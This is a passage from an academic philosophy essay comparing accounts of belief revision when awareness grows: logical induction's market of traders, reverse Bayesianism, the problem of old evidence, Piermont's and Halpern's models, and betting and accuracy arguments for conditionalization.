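Cromwell's rule is the advice never to assign a probability of 0 or 1 to anything that logic leaves open. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell's plea to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". A logical inductor with mostly default prices breaks this rule every day, but it obeys the rule in the limit. A question that the axioms leave open therefore can't end up with a price of 0 merely because nobody asked it early on.

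The limiting price also has a lower bound. Let κ(φ) be the length, in bits, of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer write out the sentence φ. Then there is a positive number C, the same for every sentence, such that if the axioms don't refute φ,

P<sub>∞</sub>(φ) ≥ C × 2<sup>−κ(φ)</sup>,

where P<sub>∞</sub>(φ) is the limiting price. Garrabrant and colleagues call results of this kind Occam bounds, because simpler sentences have a higher floor. Each extra bit halves it, so a sentence that takes ten more bits to specify has a floor 1,024 times lower.

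The bound doesn't depend on when a sentence first receives a price, so the floor is the same whether that happens on day 1 or day 1,000,000. Earman complained that a catch-all gives less and less probability to each new theory. The Occam bound avoids this by making the floor depend on a theory's complexity rather than the order in which theories are introduced. It offers little help with any particular theory, though, because Garrabrant and colleagues don't calculate C, no program can calculate κ for every sentence, and the bound doesn't apply to the price on any given day.

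### Methods nobody has used

In a logical inductor, a method of prediction takes the form of a trader in a market. Suppose one program sometimes reports an error, and whenever it does so on input n, a second program outputs 0 on the same input. A trader can exploit this pattern by buying "the second program outputs 0" and selling "the first program reports an error" whenever the first sentence has the lower price. For large n, the price of "outputs 0" on input n will be at least about as high as the price of "reports an error" by day n. The trader doesn't have to estimate how often errors occur, whereas a Bayesian hypothesis has to assign a probability to everything the agent might observe.

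The algorithm gives late traders very little to spend at first. It runs copies of each trader with different budgets and weights the copies so that trader k can lose at most 2<sup>1−k</sup> dollars in total. For trader 20 this is about two ten-thousandths of a cent. The weights never change, but a trader that makes money can place larger orders. If a copy with a budget of $2 is ahead by $6 in every plausible world, the algorithm lets it risk $8. If trader 20 doubled its stake with every success, it would need nineteen successes to reach $1.

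When traders disagree, the price depends on how much influence each has. Suppose an established trader would buy 1,000 × (0.2 − p) shares of a sentence at price p, and a newcomer would buy 0.8 − p. Their orders cancel at about 20.06 cents, so the newcomer has hardly moved the price from 20 cents. If the newcomer earns enough on other sentences to place orders as large as the established trader's, the price will be 50 cents. The ratios between old prices therefore need not stay fixed when a new trader arrives.

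So a logical inductor can start to use a method that had no effect on its earlier prices. It is doubtful that this counts as having a new idea, because the algorithm works through a list of every efficient strategy, and the method was always going to come up. If the list runs from short programs to long ones and one strategy joins the market each day, a strategy that takes 100 bits to write down joins after about 10<sup>30</sup> days. The success of earlier strategies also doesn't affect which one joins next, whereas a scientist usually builds a new theory out of parts of an old one. Logical induction shows how to treat an unfamiliar method fairly once it has been introduced, but not how anyone would think of it in a reasonable time.

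### Words that no axiom mentions

The filmgoer without the concept of film noir is like a logical inductor whose language has no symbol for it. Its designers can prepare for such cases by including spare symbols that don't appear in any axiom. In their shorter account, Garrabrant and colleagues state a theorem about an endless supply of spare symbols, b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on. Suppose the designers later use these symbols to record a series of observations, so that b₁ is true if the first observation is "yes", b₂ is true if the second is, and so on. The series 01101, where 1 means "yes", then corresponds to the sentence "not b₁, and b₂, and b₃, and not b₄, and b₅".

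The theorem compares the limiting prices of such sentences with a universal semimeasure, an idealized predictor due to Ray Solomonoff. It gives some weight to every series a program could generate, and more weight to simpler ones. It predicts almost as well as any program can, but no program can calculate it exactly. For every finite series, the limiting price is at least a fixed fraction of the weight that the universal semimeasure gives it. Someone who conditions the limiting prices on the observations so far will therefore predict later ones well, even though the designers never specified what the observations would be about.

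Spare symbols can also stand for theoretical ideas. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, the axioms are those of pure logic, so they give no information about sets, but the language also contains "∈", the symbol mathematicians use for "is a member of". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, the limiting probability that the first n axioms are all true stays above some fixed positive number, however large n is. The usual axioms of set theory form an infinite list of this kind, so if they are consistent, the reasoner's limiting probability that all of them are true is positive. If the reasoner instead treated each axiom as an independent toss of a fair coin, the probability that the first ten were all true would be 1/1,024, and the probability of the whole list would be 0.

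This is the best case for the view that a rich enough language always has room for new ideas. Any concept whose rules a program could list is already a possible use of some spare symbol. Adding the concept therefore refines something already on the list, as it does with de Canson's catch-all.

But a language can have room for a concept that the reasoner doesn't yet have. Until something connects "∈" to the reasoner's other beliefs, the symbol could equally well mean "is less than", so the price of a sentence containing it isn't a belief about sets in particular. Experience can't improve the price either. If no axiom or observation ever bears on b₁, a trader who buys "b₁" at 30 cents will always be ahead by 70 cents in some plausible worlds and behind by 30 cents in others.

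The criterion requires little in such a case, as we can show with a symmetry argument that Garrabrant and colleagues don't give. Suppose that a logical inductor's price for "b₁" settles at 30 cents, and that we then exchange "b₁" and "not b₁" throughout the market. If a trader could exploit the new market, a trader with the same exchange made in its trades could exploit the original, which is impossible. The new market is therefore a logical inductor too, but its price for "b₁" settles at 70 cents. No proof or observation will show that one of these prices is better than the other.

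Feedback begins when someone links the symbol to sentences the deductive process can settle. If an axiom states that every noir is a thriller, traders can profit whenever "the film is a noir" costs more than "the film is a thriller". If the deductive process also reports after each screening whether the film was a noir, the price can follow the pattern of past screenings. In both cases, the person who wrote the axiom or labelled the films already had the concept, so the spare symbol lets an inductor represent a concept that comes from outside.

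The designers could instead add the missing word when they need it. Suppose they run the old market for 1,000 days, then add "noir" and some axioms about it. From day 1,001 they use the prices of a logical inductor for the larger language, simulated from its first day. The combined series of prices is a logical inductor for the larger language, because changing a market's prices on finitely many days never affects whether it meets the criterion. This argument again extends what Garrabrant and colleagues prove, and it covers any finite number of additions.

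A language fixed in advance is therefore less of an obstacle to new ideas than it first appears. But the argument works whatever the old market's prices were, so the prices of familiar sentences about thrillers and comedies could all change on day 1,001 without violating the criterion. The criterion allows an agent to acquire a word but puts no condition on how her earlier beliefs should carry over, which is the question reverse Bayesianism is meant to answer.

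### Raising a credence from zero

The accounts also disagree about whether an agent can raise her credence in a proposition that she has considered and given a credence of 0. Radical probabilism doesn't allow this. Virtual evidence multiplies credences, and any multiple of 0 is 0. The martingale property also rules it out. If she thought there was a 10% chance that her credence would be 0.2 tomorrow and a 90% chance that it would still be 0, her expected credence would be 0.02, and the martingale property would require her credence today to be 0.02 as well. A credence of 0 therefore requires her to be certain that she will never raise it. A logical inductor can raise a price from 0 because its prices satisfy the martingale property only approximately, and only in the long run.

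| | Credence of 0 | No credence |
|---|---|---|
| Conditionalization | Stays at 0 | No answer |
| Radical probabilism | Stays at 0 | No answer |
| Reverse Bayesianism | Can rise if the agent discovers a new link between a known act and a known consequence | Receives a credence whose size the rule leaves open |
| Logical induction | Can rise on a later day, but tends to 0 if the axioms refute the sentence | Default price of 0 if the language can express it, otherwise no price |

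Karni and Vierø let a null state, which has zero probability, become feasible. This seems more permissive than Jeffrey's approach, but they identify null states from the agent's preferences, which don't show why the agent ignores a state. For example, one student may have considered whether university B could lead to a research job and ruled it out, while another may never have connected the two. Both are indifferent to what they would receive if B did lead to a research job, so the state is null for both. Philosophers would say that the first student has a credence of 0 and that the second may have no credence at all.

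This matters when judging whether the change is reasonable. The second student can start taking the possibility seriously without contradicting any opinion she held, while the first has to give up something she was certain of, which calls for an explanation of how she became certain. A rule that treats both students the same way can describe what they do next, but it can't show whether either of them made a mistake.

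### Evidence that is older than the theory

The problem of old evidence arises when a new theory explains something already known, as general relativity did with Mercury's orbit. In 1983 Daniel Garber and Richard Jeffrey suggested that appealing to logical uncertainty might solve it. On Garber's account, physicists already knew about the orbit but learned that the theory implied it. That discovery could raise their confidence in the theory without any new observation.

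A logical inductor can represent this discovery with a price for "the theory implies the anomaly", which tends to $1 if there is a proof. But the criterion doesn't then force up the price of the theory. If a theory implies something false, its price must fall to $0, because otherwise traders could sell it at a profit. No matching trade exists for a theory that implies something true, since false theories have true consequences too. This is an advantage, because if every newly proved success raised a theory's price by a fixed amount, someone could push the price up by proving its successes first and leaving its failures until later.

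The new theory may also arrive as a trader, but a trader that joins late earns nothing from past days. By the time a trader based on general relativity joins the market, the price of the sentence describing Mercury's orbit is already close to $1, so buying it brings almost no profit. Abram Demski has contrasted this with a Bayesian who follows Solomonoff. She gives each new hypothesis a prior based on the length of its description, then multiplies it by the probability the hypothesis assigns to all the evidence so far. She regards the hypothesis's late arrival as a delay in her calculations, and does the calculation she would have done at the start if she could have.

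Giving a new theory credit for explaining old evidence makes cheating possible. The Alignment Forum's entry *Problem of Old Evidence* describes a Dr. Bad, who builds a theory of gravity to fit what is already known about Mercury's orbit. He could not have predicted the orbit in advance, because he wouldn't have known what to predict. Defenders of simplicity priors reply that his theory's length shows that he cheated, because it has to contain information about Mercury that Einstein's equations are too short to hide. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter has defended this solution.

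To illustrate the penalty, suppose that 20 yes-or-no results are on record, the accepted theory treats each as the toss of a fair coin, and two new theories both fit all 20. The fit favours each new theory over the accepted one by 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million to one. If one of them was proposed honestly and takes 5 more bits to describe than the accepted theory, its prior is 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 times lower, and it ends up ahead by 2<sup>15</sup>, or about 33,000 to one. If the other, Dr. Bad's, takes 20 extra bits because it stores the results, its prior is 2<sup>20</sup> times lower, and it ends up level with the accepted theory. The same penalty would handle the hypotheses tailored to the data that troubled the open-minded Bayesian, who could give each new hypothesis whatever prior she liked.

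The penalty depends on measuring length correctly. No algorithm can find the shortest description of every theory, and scientists can hide complexity in the extra assumptions they use to derive predictions. Length also depends on vocabulary. If a new concept shortens a theory by 10 bits, it raises the theory's prior by a factor of 1,024 relative to theories it doesn't shorten. A Bayesian who chose her vocabulary after seeing the data could do what Dr. Bad does by hiding the answer in a definition. She can prevent this by choosing the language first, but then she may penalize a good theory for its length because her language lacks the right words for it.

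The market can deal with Dr. Bad without measuring the length of either theory. Both theories start with a small stake and have to bet on the twenty-first result. If the honest theory keeps predicting correctly, its stake grows, while Dr. Bad's has no more stored answers. This protection takes time, especially where new data are rare. Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, and astronomers first tested its prediction about the bending of starlight during the eclipse of 1919. If only new predictions counted, the theory's success in explaining Mercury's orbit would have given it no support in the meantime.

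The delay need not be total, because old evidence can affect which bets a late trader makes. Garrabrant and colleagues allow a trader's strategy to depend on the whole history of prices, so a late trader can test its method against old results before buying. Another could learn that theories which explain old anomalies tend to succeed later, and buy shares in them. But old evidence can't increase the money a trader has to bet with. Paying a late trader for bets it would have made on past days would require recalculating the whole market, because its orders would have changed the prices at which everyone else traded.

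The other two accounts leave the matter to judgment, and neither protects against Dr. Bad. A radical probabilist may raise her credence in general relativity when she sees that it explains the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, if her credence was already above 0. A reverse Bayesian can consider the anomaly when she first gives the theory a credence, because the ratio rule doesn't determine how high that credence should be.

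Demski sees good reasons to ignore old evidence, especially when it has influenced the search for hypotheses, but he doesn't think a theory of reasoning should entirely rule out credit for explaining it. He proposes asking whether anyone could work out what a hypothesis predicts. Given the equations of general relativity, a stranger can calculate the same orbit for Mercury as Einstein did, so there is little room for hindsight. But if the hypothesis is that a certain sage is always right, only the sage can say what it predicts, so it should earn credit only for predictions made in advance. This test would limit hindsight after someone has stated a theory, but it wouldn't expose Dr. Bad if he had written his answer into the equations. Detecting that would still require a penalty for length or a new prediction.

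## Whether becoming aware can be separated from learning

A physicist who hears of general relativity and gives it credit for explaining Mercury's orbit seems both to acquire a new hypothesis and to weigh evidence she already had. A defender of reverse Bayesianism can describe every counterexample to the ratio rule as two such steps. The agent first extends her credences to the new possibilities without changing the old ratios, then learns something in the ordinary way, which changes the ratios. If the rule governs only the first step, the counterexamples don't refute it. Both steps assume that the agent has already decided which new propositions correspond to her old ones, a stage Roussos calls awareness revision.

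### The cinema owner in two steps

The filmgoer who thought of easy and hard language raised her credence in "thriller" from 0.5 to 0.62, because she expected this owner to choose easy language and associated easy language with thrillers. To separate becoming aware from learning, suppose she at first gives "easy" and "hard" 0.5 each. She thinks a thriller has probability 0.7 if the language is easy and 0.3 if it is hard, so her credence in a thriller is still 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5. A Jeffrey update then raises "easy" to 0.8 without changing the conditional credences, which brings her credence in a thriller to 0.62.

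| | Before | After the extension | After the Jeffrey update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy thriller | none | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Hard thriller | none | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Easy comedy | none | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Hard comedy | none | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Total for thriller | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Total for comedy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 |

The arithmetic is correct, but the middle column doesn't describe anything the filmgoer thought. She had long considered the owner simple-minded, so easy and hard language never seemed equally likely to her. The 0.5 comes from the ratio rule, because with conditional credences of 0.7 and 0.3, only a credence of 0.5 in "easy" keeps "thriller" at 0.5.

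The same change can be split differently. She could give "easy" 0.8 at once and treat language and genre as independent, with 0.4 for each easy cell and 0.1 for each hard one. This also keeps "thriller" at 0.5. She could then use Adams conditioning, the rule for changes in conditional credences, to raise her credence in a thriller to 0.7 given easy language and lower it to 0.3 given hard language. She ends with the same four credences. She learns about tonight's film in the first version and about thrillers in the second, and nothing in the example favours either version.

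Steele and Stefánsson reject both kinds of second step. They call the step an "odd, spontaneous learning event" that would be hard to rationalize. The filmgoer hears nothing new about the owner, the film or thrillers between the two steps, so it is unclear what she is supposed to have learned.

### What could prompt the second step

In *Awareness and equilibrium* (2013), Hill separates pure changes in awareness, such as starting to wonder whether the ozone layer has a hole in it, from compound changes, such as finding out that it has one. His earlier *Awareness dynamics* (2010) models pure changes without any revision of beliefs. In the later paper, he asks whether a pure change can give someone a reason to revise a belief.

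One of Hill's examples is Tom, a doctor who was once the regional specialist in a certain disease and believed that a particular drug had a good chance of curing it. He then moved to another hospital and spent two years without treating a case or reading an article about the disease. When a patient with it arrives, Tom remembers his old belief but is no longer confident enough to prescribe the drug. It is hard to say what new information he has received. Perhaps he has learned that he didn't keep up with the research. But if he had known two years earlier that he would stop reading, he would have had no reason to give up the belief then. Hill proposes that Tom is re-evaluating an old belief, and that he does so now because the patient's arrival is his first opportunity.

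Thinking about difficulty might likewise be the filmgoer's first chance to reconsider "thriller" in light of what she knows about the owner. That would give her a reason for the second step, but it would weaken the defender's position, because Hill concludes that a change in awareness can rationally change someone's beliefs without any new information. The comparison is also imperfect, because Tom's belief is out of date and somebody has reminded him of an old question, whereas the filmgoer's 0.5 is recent and her question is new. Hill leaves open how people should re-evaluate their beliefs, so his proposal explains when she might reconsider but not why she should arrive at 0.62.

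Hill argues against a view he finds in the philosopher Isaac Levi, who distinguished what a person is committed to believing from what she realizes she is committed to. On this view the filmgoer was committed to 0.62 all along, and becoming aware only brought her closer to recognizing it. Hill replies that if becoming aware can change her commitments, the order in which she thinks of things may affect what she ends up believing. There might then be no single set of beliefs she would hold if she were aware of everything.

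In other cases the evidence for the second step is easy to identify. *Dynamic Awareness*, by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the economist Evan Piermont, points out that a customer who has never heard of hygiene ratings can infer nothing from the absence of one in a restaurant's window. Suppose she has a credence of 0.5 in "the kitchen is clean" and then becomes aware of ratings. She thinks a clean restaurant would display its rating with probability 0.9 and a dirty one with probability 0.1. She can first extend her credences to propositions about ratings while keeping her credence in "clean" at 0.5. She can then conditionalize on the empty window, which lowers that credence to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.45) = 0.1. She had seen the window before, but had no proposition about ratings to describe what she saw.

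The defender could try to give the owner's character the role of the window. The middle column would then represent what the filmgoer thinks about difficulty leaving the owner aside, and the second step would add his character as evidence favouring easy language by 4 to 1. This makes better sense of the 0.5. But she already knew what the owner was like, and conditionalizing on something she is certain of doesn't change her probabilities. She would have to imagine not knowing it, much as the hygiene inspector went back to the priors she would have had before the meal. She would also have to be sure that the owner's character had not influenced her original 0.5, or she would count it twice.

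### The price of an unrestricted second step

A radical probabilist doesn't need to find a trigger for a change in credence. Jeffrey's cloth buyer could lower her credence that her sister would like the cloth merely by thinking about a carpet, and Jeffrey would not have asked her to name a proposition she had learned. Steele and Stefánsson don't discuss this reply, but their objection is much weaker against someone who accepts fluid updates, because such a person allows credences to change spontaneously.

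The reply saves the ratio rule by emptying it. Take any old credences that are positive in every old cell, and any new credences that are positive in every new cell. An intermediate set of credences that keeps the old ratios is easy to construct:

- For a refinement, divide the credence of each old cell equally among the finer cells that replace it.
- For an expansion, halve every old credence and divide the remaining 1/2 equally among the new cells.

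The intermediate credences are positive everywhere. Any change from one positive set of credences to another on the same finite algebra is a Jeffrey update on the finest partition, so Jeffrey's formula can take the agent from the intermediate credences to the new ones. Every such growth in awareness therefore splits into an extension that obeys the ratio rule, followed by a Jeffrey update, whatever the old and new credences are.

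Suppose the filmgoer thinks of easy and hard language and, for no reason, becomes 99% confident of a thriller, with 0.495 in each thriller cell and 0.005 in each comedy cell. The defender can say that she first gave all four cells 0.25, which keeps the old ratio, and then made a Jeffrey update. An observer who sees only her credences before and after can never show that she broke the rule. The same defence would make the urn experiments of Becker and colleagues irrelevant to the rule, because no pair of positive estimates could have counted against it. A defender who wants to claim their results as support has to put limits on the Jeffrey update.

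One restriction is to allow only a Jeffrey update on the new distinction, so that the filmgoer may change her mind about the film's difficulty but not about how difficulty relates to genre. This can be tested. Her credence in a thriller after the extension is a weighted average of her credences in a thriller given "easy" and given "hard", so her old credence of 0.5 must lie between them. The original example passes, with credences of 0.3 and 0.7. If she had ended with 0.7 given "easy" and 0.6 given "hard", she would have failed, because both exceed 0.5. But the test is fair only if the new idea gave her no reason to reconsider anything except difficulty. Skyrms calls this condition sufficiency, and the filmgoer could pass the test without meeting it.

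### Ruling out part of an old possibility

In *Unforeseen Evidence*, Piermont (2021) requires the second step to be conditionalization. The agent first extends her old credences to a richer algebra without changing any of them, then rules out whatever the evidence excludes. When awareness doesn't grow, this rule, which he calls extended Bayesianism, reduces to ordinary conditionalization.

In his example, a patient knows that one of three diseases explains his symptoms. He gives disease A 1/2 and diseases B and C 1/4 each. His doctor then tells him that C has two variants, C1 and C2, and that his tests rule out C2. He had never heard of the variants, so he has no credence in "not C2" to conditionalize on. He might extend his credences by dividing C equally:

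| | Before | After the extension | After ruling out C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4/7 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/7 |
| C1 | none | 1/8 | 1/7 |
| C2 | none | 1/8 | 0 |
| Total for C | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/7 |

The intermediate column may be hypothetical, since the patient can do everything at once. Piermont therefore proves that an observer can test the rule from the first and last columns alone. Write P for the old credences and P⁺ for the new ones. Anything that had credence 0 must keep it, and if the evidence rules out no part of an old proposition E, then for every other old proposition F,

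P(E) × P⁺(F) ≤ P⁺(E) × P(F).

In other words, E can't become less likely relative to F. If the evidence also leaves F intact, F can't become less likely relative to E either, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. The patient must keep A twice as likely as B, and C may become less likely relative to both but not more. He may reverse a preference between two bets only if the one he used to prefer would have paid out in some case he has now ruled out. If each of several rounds of discovery obeys the rule, the change from the first credences to the last does too, so an observer who sees only those two sets of credences can still detect some violations.

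This gives the ratio rule a second step with a clear rationale, and it suits the restaurant window example, but the cinema owner example remains a problem for the rule. The filmgoer still gives "hard" a credence of 0.2, so she has ruled nothing out, and Piermont's rule requires her credence in a thriller to stay at 0.5.

If she did rule out hard language completely, the rule would barely constrain her. Each of her old possibilities has an easy part and a hard part, so the evidence leaves none of them intact and the inequality never applies. She could reach a credence of 0.99 in a thriller by giving easy thrillers 0.495, hard thrillers 0.005, easy comedies 0.005 and hard comedies 0.495, and then conditionalizing on "easy". Piermont accepts this result and compares such evidence to a paradigm shift, because it changes how the agent sees every possibility she had considered. He doesn't mention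 the awkward consequence that her credence in a thriller must be exactly 0.5 if her credence in "hard" ends at 0.001, but may be anything if it ends at 0.

### Learning from having missed something

In *Dynamic Awareness*, becoming aware of a new idea already involves learning. An agent can suspect that she is unaware of something. Halpern and Piermont represent this suspicion by including "shadow propositions", which are placeholders for ideas she can't yet describe, in some of the states she considers possible. When she conceives a new idea, she rules out every state with too few placeholders for it, conditionalizes on the states that remain, and matches the idea with a placeholder in each of them. She learns whether the idea is true in a separate, later step, by ordinary conditionalization.

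In their example, an agent who is nearly sure that he has thought of everything relevant sees somebody else act strangely. Suppose he gives probability 0.9 to having missed nothing and 0.1 to having missed something. He thinks the other person is rational with probability 0.2 if he has missed nothing and 0.8 if he has missed something, so his overall credence that the person is rational is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. He then becomes aware of a consideration that had not occurred to him. He now knows that he had missed something, so his credence rises to 0.8, even though nobody has told him whether the consideration applies. The ratio of his credence in "rational" to his credence in "irrational" has gone from about 1:3 to 4:1.

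The agent's credences change because he has learned a fact about himself, that he had missed something. His new credence in any old proposition must equal his old credence in it given that there was something to discover. An observer who had asked him for that conditional credence beforehand could check whether the two match. If he had given no probability to having missed something, *Dynamic Awareness* places no constraint on what he believes next, just as conditionalization doesn't determine what to believe after an event of probability 0.

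The original filmgoer falls under this exception, since she never suspected that her list was incomplete. A more suspicious filmgoer would follow the rule, but it would not explain her move to 0.62. What she rules out depends only on how many new basic propositions the idea contains, so thinking of easy language and thinking of subtitles would each move her credence in "thriller" by the same amount if they added the same number. In the cinema example, her change in credence also depends on what the new idea is about and on what she knows about the owner and thrillers. The model covers what she can learn from having overlooked something, but leaves what she can learn from the idea's content to a further step.

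### Small doubts about the old credences

Schipper's October 2025 note gives a third way to restrict the second step. The filmgoer was 90% confident in a 1:1 ratio of thrillers to comedies, then switched to 2:1. She had extended every assignment of credences without changing its ratio, and she appeared to break the rule only because she then adopted the single extension she was most confident in.

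Her doubt about the 1:1 ratio was 10% in that example, but it can be as small as one likes. Let her confidence in equal credences for "thriller" and "comedy" be 1 − 1/n, and let her confidence in a 2:1 ratio be 1/n. If she sees n ways to extend the first assignment and divides her confidence equally among them, each gets

(1 − 1/n) / n,

which is less than 1/n. If she sees only one way to extend the second assignment, it keeps the whole 1/n and wins. With n = 100, she was 99% confident in the 1:1 ratio, yet each of its hundred extensions gets 0.99%, and the single extension of the 2:1 ratio gets 1%. That extension might give 1/2 to easy thrillers and 1/6 to each of the other three cells.

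Schipper adapts this procedure from the economist Pietro Ortoleva, whose agents reconsider their choice of credences only after an event they had thought very improbable. In Schipper's version, a new idea is enough to make agents reconsider, even if no event occurs.

The model still rules out some changes, because the agent can end up only with ratios to which she had already given some confidence. A filmgoer who had considered only 1:1 and 2:1 could not arrive at 3:1. But an observer can't tell from her choices before the discovery which changes are ruled out, since those choices reveal only the assignment she had adopted and not the others she had considered. It is also strange that she abandons the 1:1 ratio because she can think of many ways to extend it, not because anything about easy language or the owner counts against it. If she had treated the hundred extensions as minor variants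 of a single view, she would have kept the ratio.

### Prices that move together

Logical induction has no separate step for becoming aware. Each day the algorithm looks for a list of prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, and it does this for new and familiar sentences at the same time. Suppose that yesterday "the film is a thriller" cost 50 cents and nobody had traded in "the language is easy". Today one trader orders 0.8 − p shares of "easy" when its price is p. Another has noticed the link with thrillers. If q is the price of "thriller", it orders

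0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) − q

shares of "thriller". If no one else places a significant order, both orders vanish when "easy" costs 80 cents and "thriller" costs 62. The algorithm never has to pass through a stage at which "easy" costs 50 cents and "thriller" keeps its old price.

The old ratio can still influence the result, but only if a trader bets on it. If a third trader orders 0.5 − q shares of "thriller", the price settles at 56 cents, halfway between 50 and 62. Gains or losses on these trades then change how much each trader can stake on the next new idea.

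## What betting arguments and trust in one's later beliefs can require

A betting argument tries to show that an agent who breaks some rule will accept bets that together lose her money. If the rule concerns a change of credence, the bookmaker offers some bets before the change and others after it, so he must know something about what she will come to believe. When the change comes from growing awareness, the agent herself often doesn't know this beforehand.

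### What a bookmaker may know

The cloth buyer had credence 0.5 that the cloth was red and 0.9 that her sister would like it if it was. Suppose she will learn the colour for certain tomorrow. If the cloth is red, her credence that her sister will like it will drop to 0.6, although conditionalization requires 0.9. A bookmaker who knows this can make three trades:

1. Today he sells her, for 90 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if her sister likes the cloth. He refunds the price if the cloth isn't red.
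2. Today he also sells her, for 15 cents, a ticket that pays 30 cents if the cloth is red.
3. Tomorrow, if the cloth is red, he buys from her, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if her sister likes the cloth.

She considers each trade fair when she makes it. If the cloth is red, the payouts on the two tickets on her sister's opinion cancel out, leaving her 30 cents down, and she makes 15 cents on the other ticket. If it isn't red, she loses 15 cents on that other ticket and gets a refund on the first ticket. She is 15 cents worse off either way.

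The bookmaker needed to know that her credence would be too low. If he had known it would rise to 0.95, he would have had to buy the ticket on her sister's opinion today and sell it back to her tomorrow. If it might equally well have been 0.85 or 0.95, no bets could have guaranteed him a profit.

A sure loss counts against an agent's rationality only if the bookmaker used no information that she lacked. Someone who has already seen the end of a race can win money from any bettor, however rational. An agent with a settled plan for updating knows everything the bookmaker needs to know. The buyer who changed her mind on the way home, when she thought of her sister's carpet, had no such plan, and a bookmaker who foresaw that she would think of it would have known more than she did.

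One objection is that, with this restriction, the betting argument establishes little on its own. To decide which bookmakers are fair, we have to say what the agent could have known at the time, and a general account of that would already be most of a theory of rational belief. If we instead go by what she actually believed, the requirements on her are weaker the less she knows about herself, and an engineer could make an artificial agent "rational" by making it bad at predicting its own updates.

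Logical induction offers a reply, because it specifies which opponents count. It admits every trader that can work out its orders in polynomial time, whether or not the reasoner could have predicted them. Its algorithm shows that a computable reasoner can avoid being exploited by any of these traders, and convergence, calibration and self-trust follow from that one condition. Betting also guided the discovery, since the criterion came first and the algorithm came from trying to satisfy it. The objector may answer that the real achievement was finding out what a computable reasoner can do, and that talk of betting only describes the result, but this undervalues betting's role in the discovery.

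The bookmaker's computation must be limited, because a bookmaker with a program's code and inputs and a much faster computer could calculate the program's later credences in advance.

The filmgoer could not have learned about dramas through any amount of calculation. A betting argument can show that she was irrational to leave them out only if it allows bookmakers who have thought of them. But by that standard nearly everyone is irrational, because nearly everyone's list of possibilities is incomplete.

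### Six arguments for conditionalization

Philosophers have several arguments for conditionalization besides this one, and Pettigrew asks what each would require if the agent's awareness grew but her evidence didn't. He considers six, in three pairs. In each pair, one argument appeals to the practical value of the agent's credences and the other to their accuracy.

Peter Brown's argument (1976) is about updating plans, which specify new credences for each piece of evidence that an agent might receive. She will later use those credences to make some decision. Brown proved that, by her current credences, a plan to conditionalize has at least as high an expected utility as any other plan, whatever the decision. Every plan that departs from conditionalization does worse for some decision. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace (2006) proved a similar result with accuracy in place of utility. Both arguments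 also need the premise that she should carry out her plan unless something gives her a reason to drop it.

The filmgoer can't plan how to respond to the thought of dramas without having that thought. Pettigrew thinks this problem is manageable, because a plan could be a disposition she doesn't know she has. It could also be a way of judging her afterward, so that her change of credence is rational if some rational plan would have led to it. A greater obstacle is calculating a plan's expected utility, which requires knowing which credences the plan would give her in each possibility on her list. In Brown's setting, each possibility determines what the agent will learn. But "French thriller" doesn't determine whether the filmgoer will think of dramas, so her plan has no expected utility. Pettigrew concludes that these two arguments support only a norm he calls Anything Goes, which places no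 constraint on the new credences.

A defender could do the calculation on the agent's behalf, with credences that extend hers to cover the ways her awareness might grow. In this calculation she would be like someone who was sure to learn only a tautology, so the result would be Conservatism, the norm that she should keep every credence she already had. Pettigrew replies that this begs the question, because it assumes that her old credences are still the right standpoint from which to judge the new ones.

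David Lewis's argument, in the version Pettigrew uses, combines two requirements. The first, the Weak Reflection Principle, requires an agent's current credences to be a mixture, or weighted average, of the credences her plan might lead her to adopt. The second requires her to become certain of whatever she learns. Together they imply that she should plan to conditionalize. An agent who violates the Weak Reflection Principle will accept bets, some now and some later, that together lose her money in every case on her list. R. A. Briggs and Pettigrew gave a similar argument about accuracy in 2020, which Michael Nielsen later corrected. If an agent violates the principle, some other combination of earlier and later credences would be more accurate in total, however the world turned out.

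The Weak Reflection Principle doesn't refer to evidence, so it applies to awareness growth without adjustment. But it allows some strange plans. Suppose your credence that Jan is on the left is 1/2. You plan to lower it to 5/12 if you come to distinguish socialists from communists, and to raise it to 7/12 if you come to distinguish social from fiscal conservatives. You have no reason for either change, but the average of the two planned credences is 1/2, so your plan satisfies the principle.

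The principle is weaker still if plans are used only to judge people afterward. The filmgoer who thought of easy and hard language raised her credence in a thriller from 0.5 to 0.99 for no reason. Some plan would have taken her to 0.99 after that thought and to 0.01 after a different one, averaging to her original 0.5. A similar plan exists for any change she might make.

Dmitri Gallow (2019) argues for conditionalization without appealing to plans. When evidence rules out some possibilities, Gallow says, the agent should stop caring how accurate her credences would be in them. She should then adopt the credences that, judged by her old ones, have the highest expected accuracy in the remaining possibilities, and she always gets these by conditionalizing. A practical version replaces accuracy with utility. When she refines her possibilities, she rules nothing out, so, judged by her old credences,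 she can't do better than to keep them. After an expansion, she can't do the calculation, because her old possibilities no longer cover every case.

| Arguments | After a refinement | After an expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Brown; Greaves and Wallace | No constraint | No constraint |
| Lewis; Briggs and Pettigrew | The plan's possible results must average to the old credences | The same |
| Gallow; the practical version | Keep every old credence | No constraint |

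Only Gallow's argument and its practical version directly support the ratio rule, and they do so only for refinement, where keeping the ratios is equivalent to keeping the old credences. None of the six arguments requires the filmgoer to keep her ratios when she thinks of dramas.

### When old credences lose their authority

Pettigrew thinks Conservatism is too strict even for refinement. Suppose you know nothing about Jan's politics and give "liberal", "centrist" and "conservative" 1/3 each. You then discover that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. Pettigrew thinks you could reasonably give each of the four positions 1/4, because you would have done so if you had known about all four from the start. Your credence that Jan is a liberal would then rise from 1/3 to 1/2, and the ratio of your credence in "liberal" to your credence in "conservative" would go from 1:1 to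 2:1.

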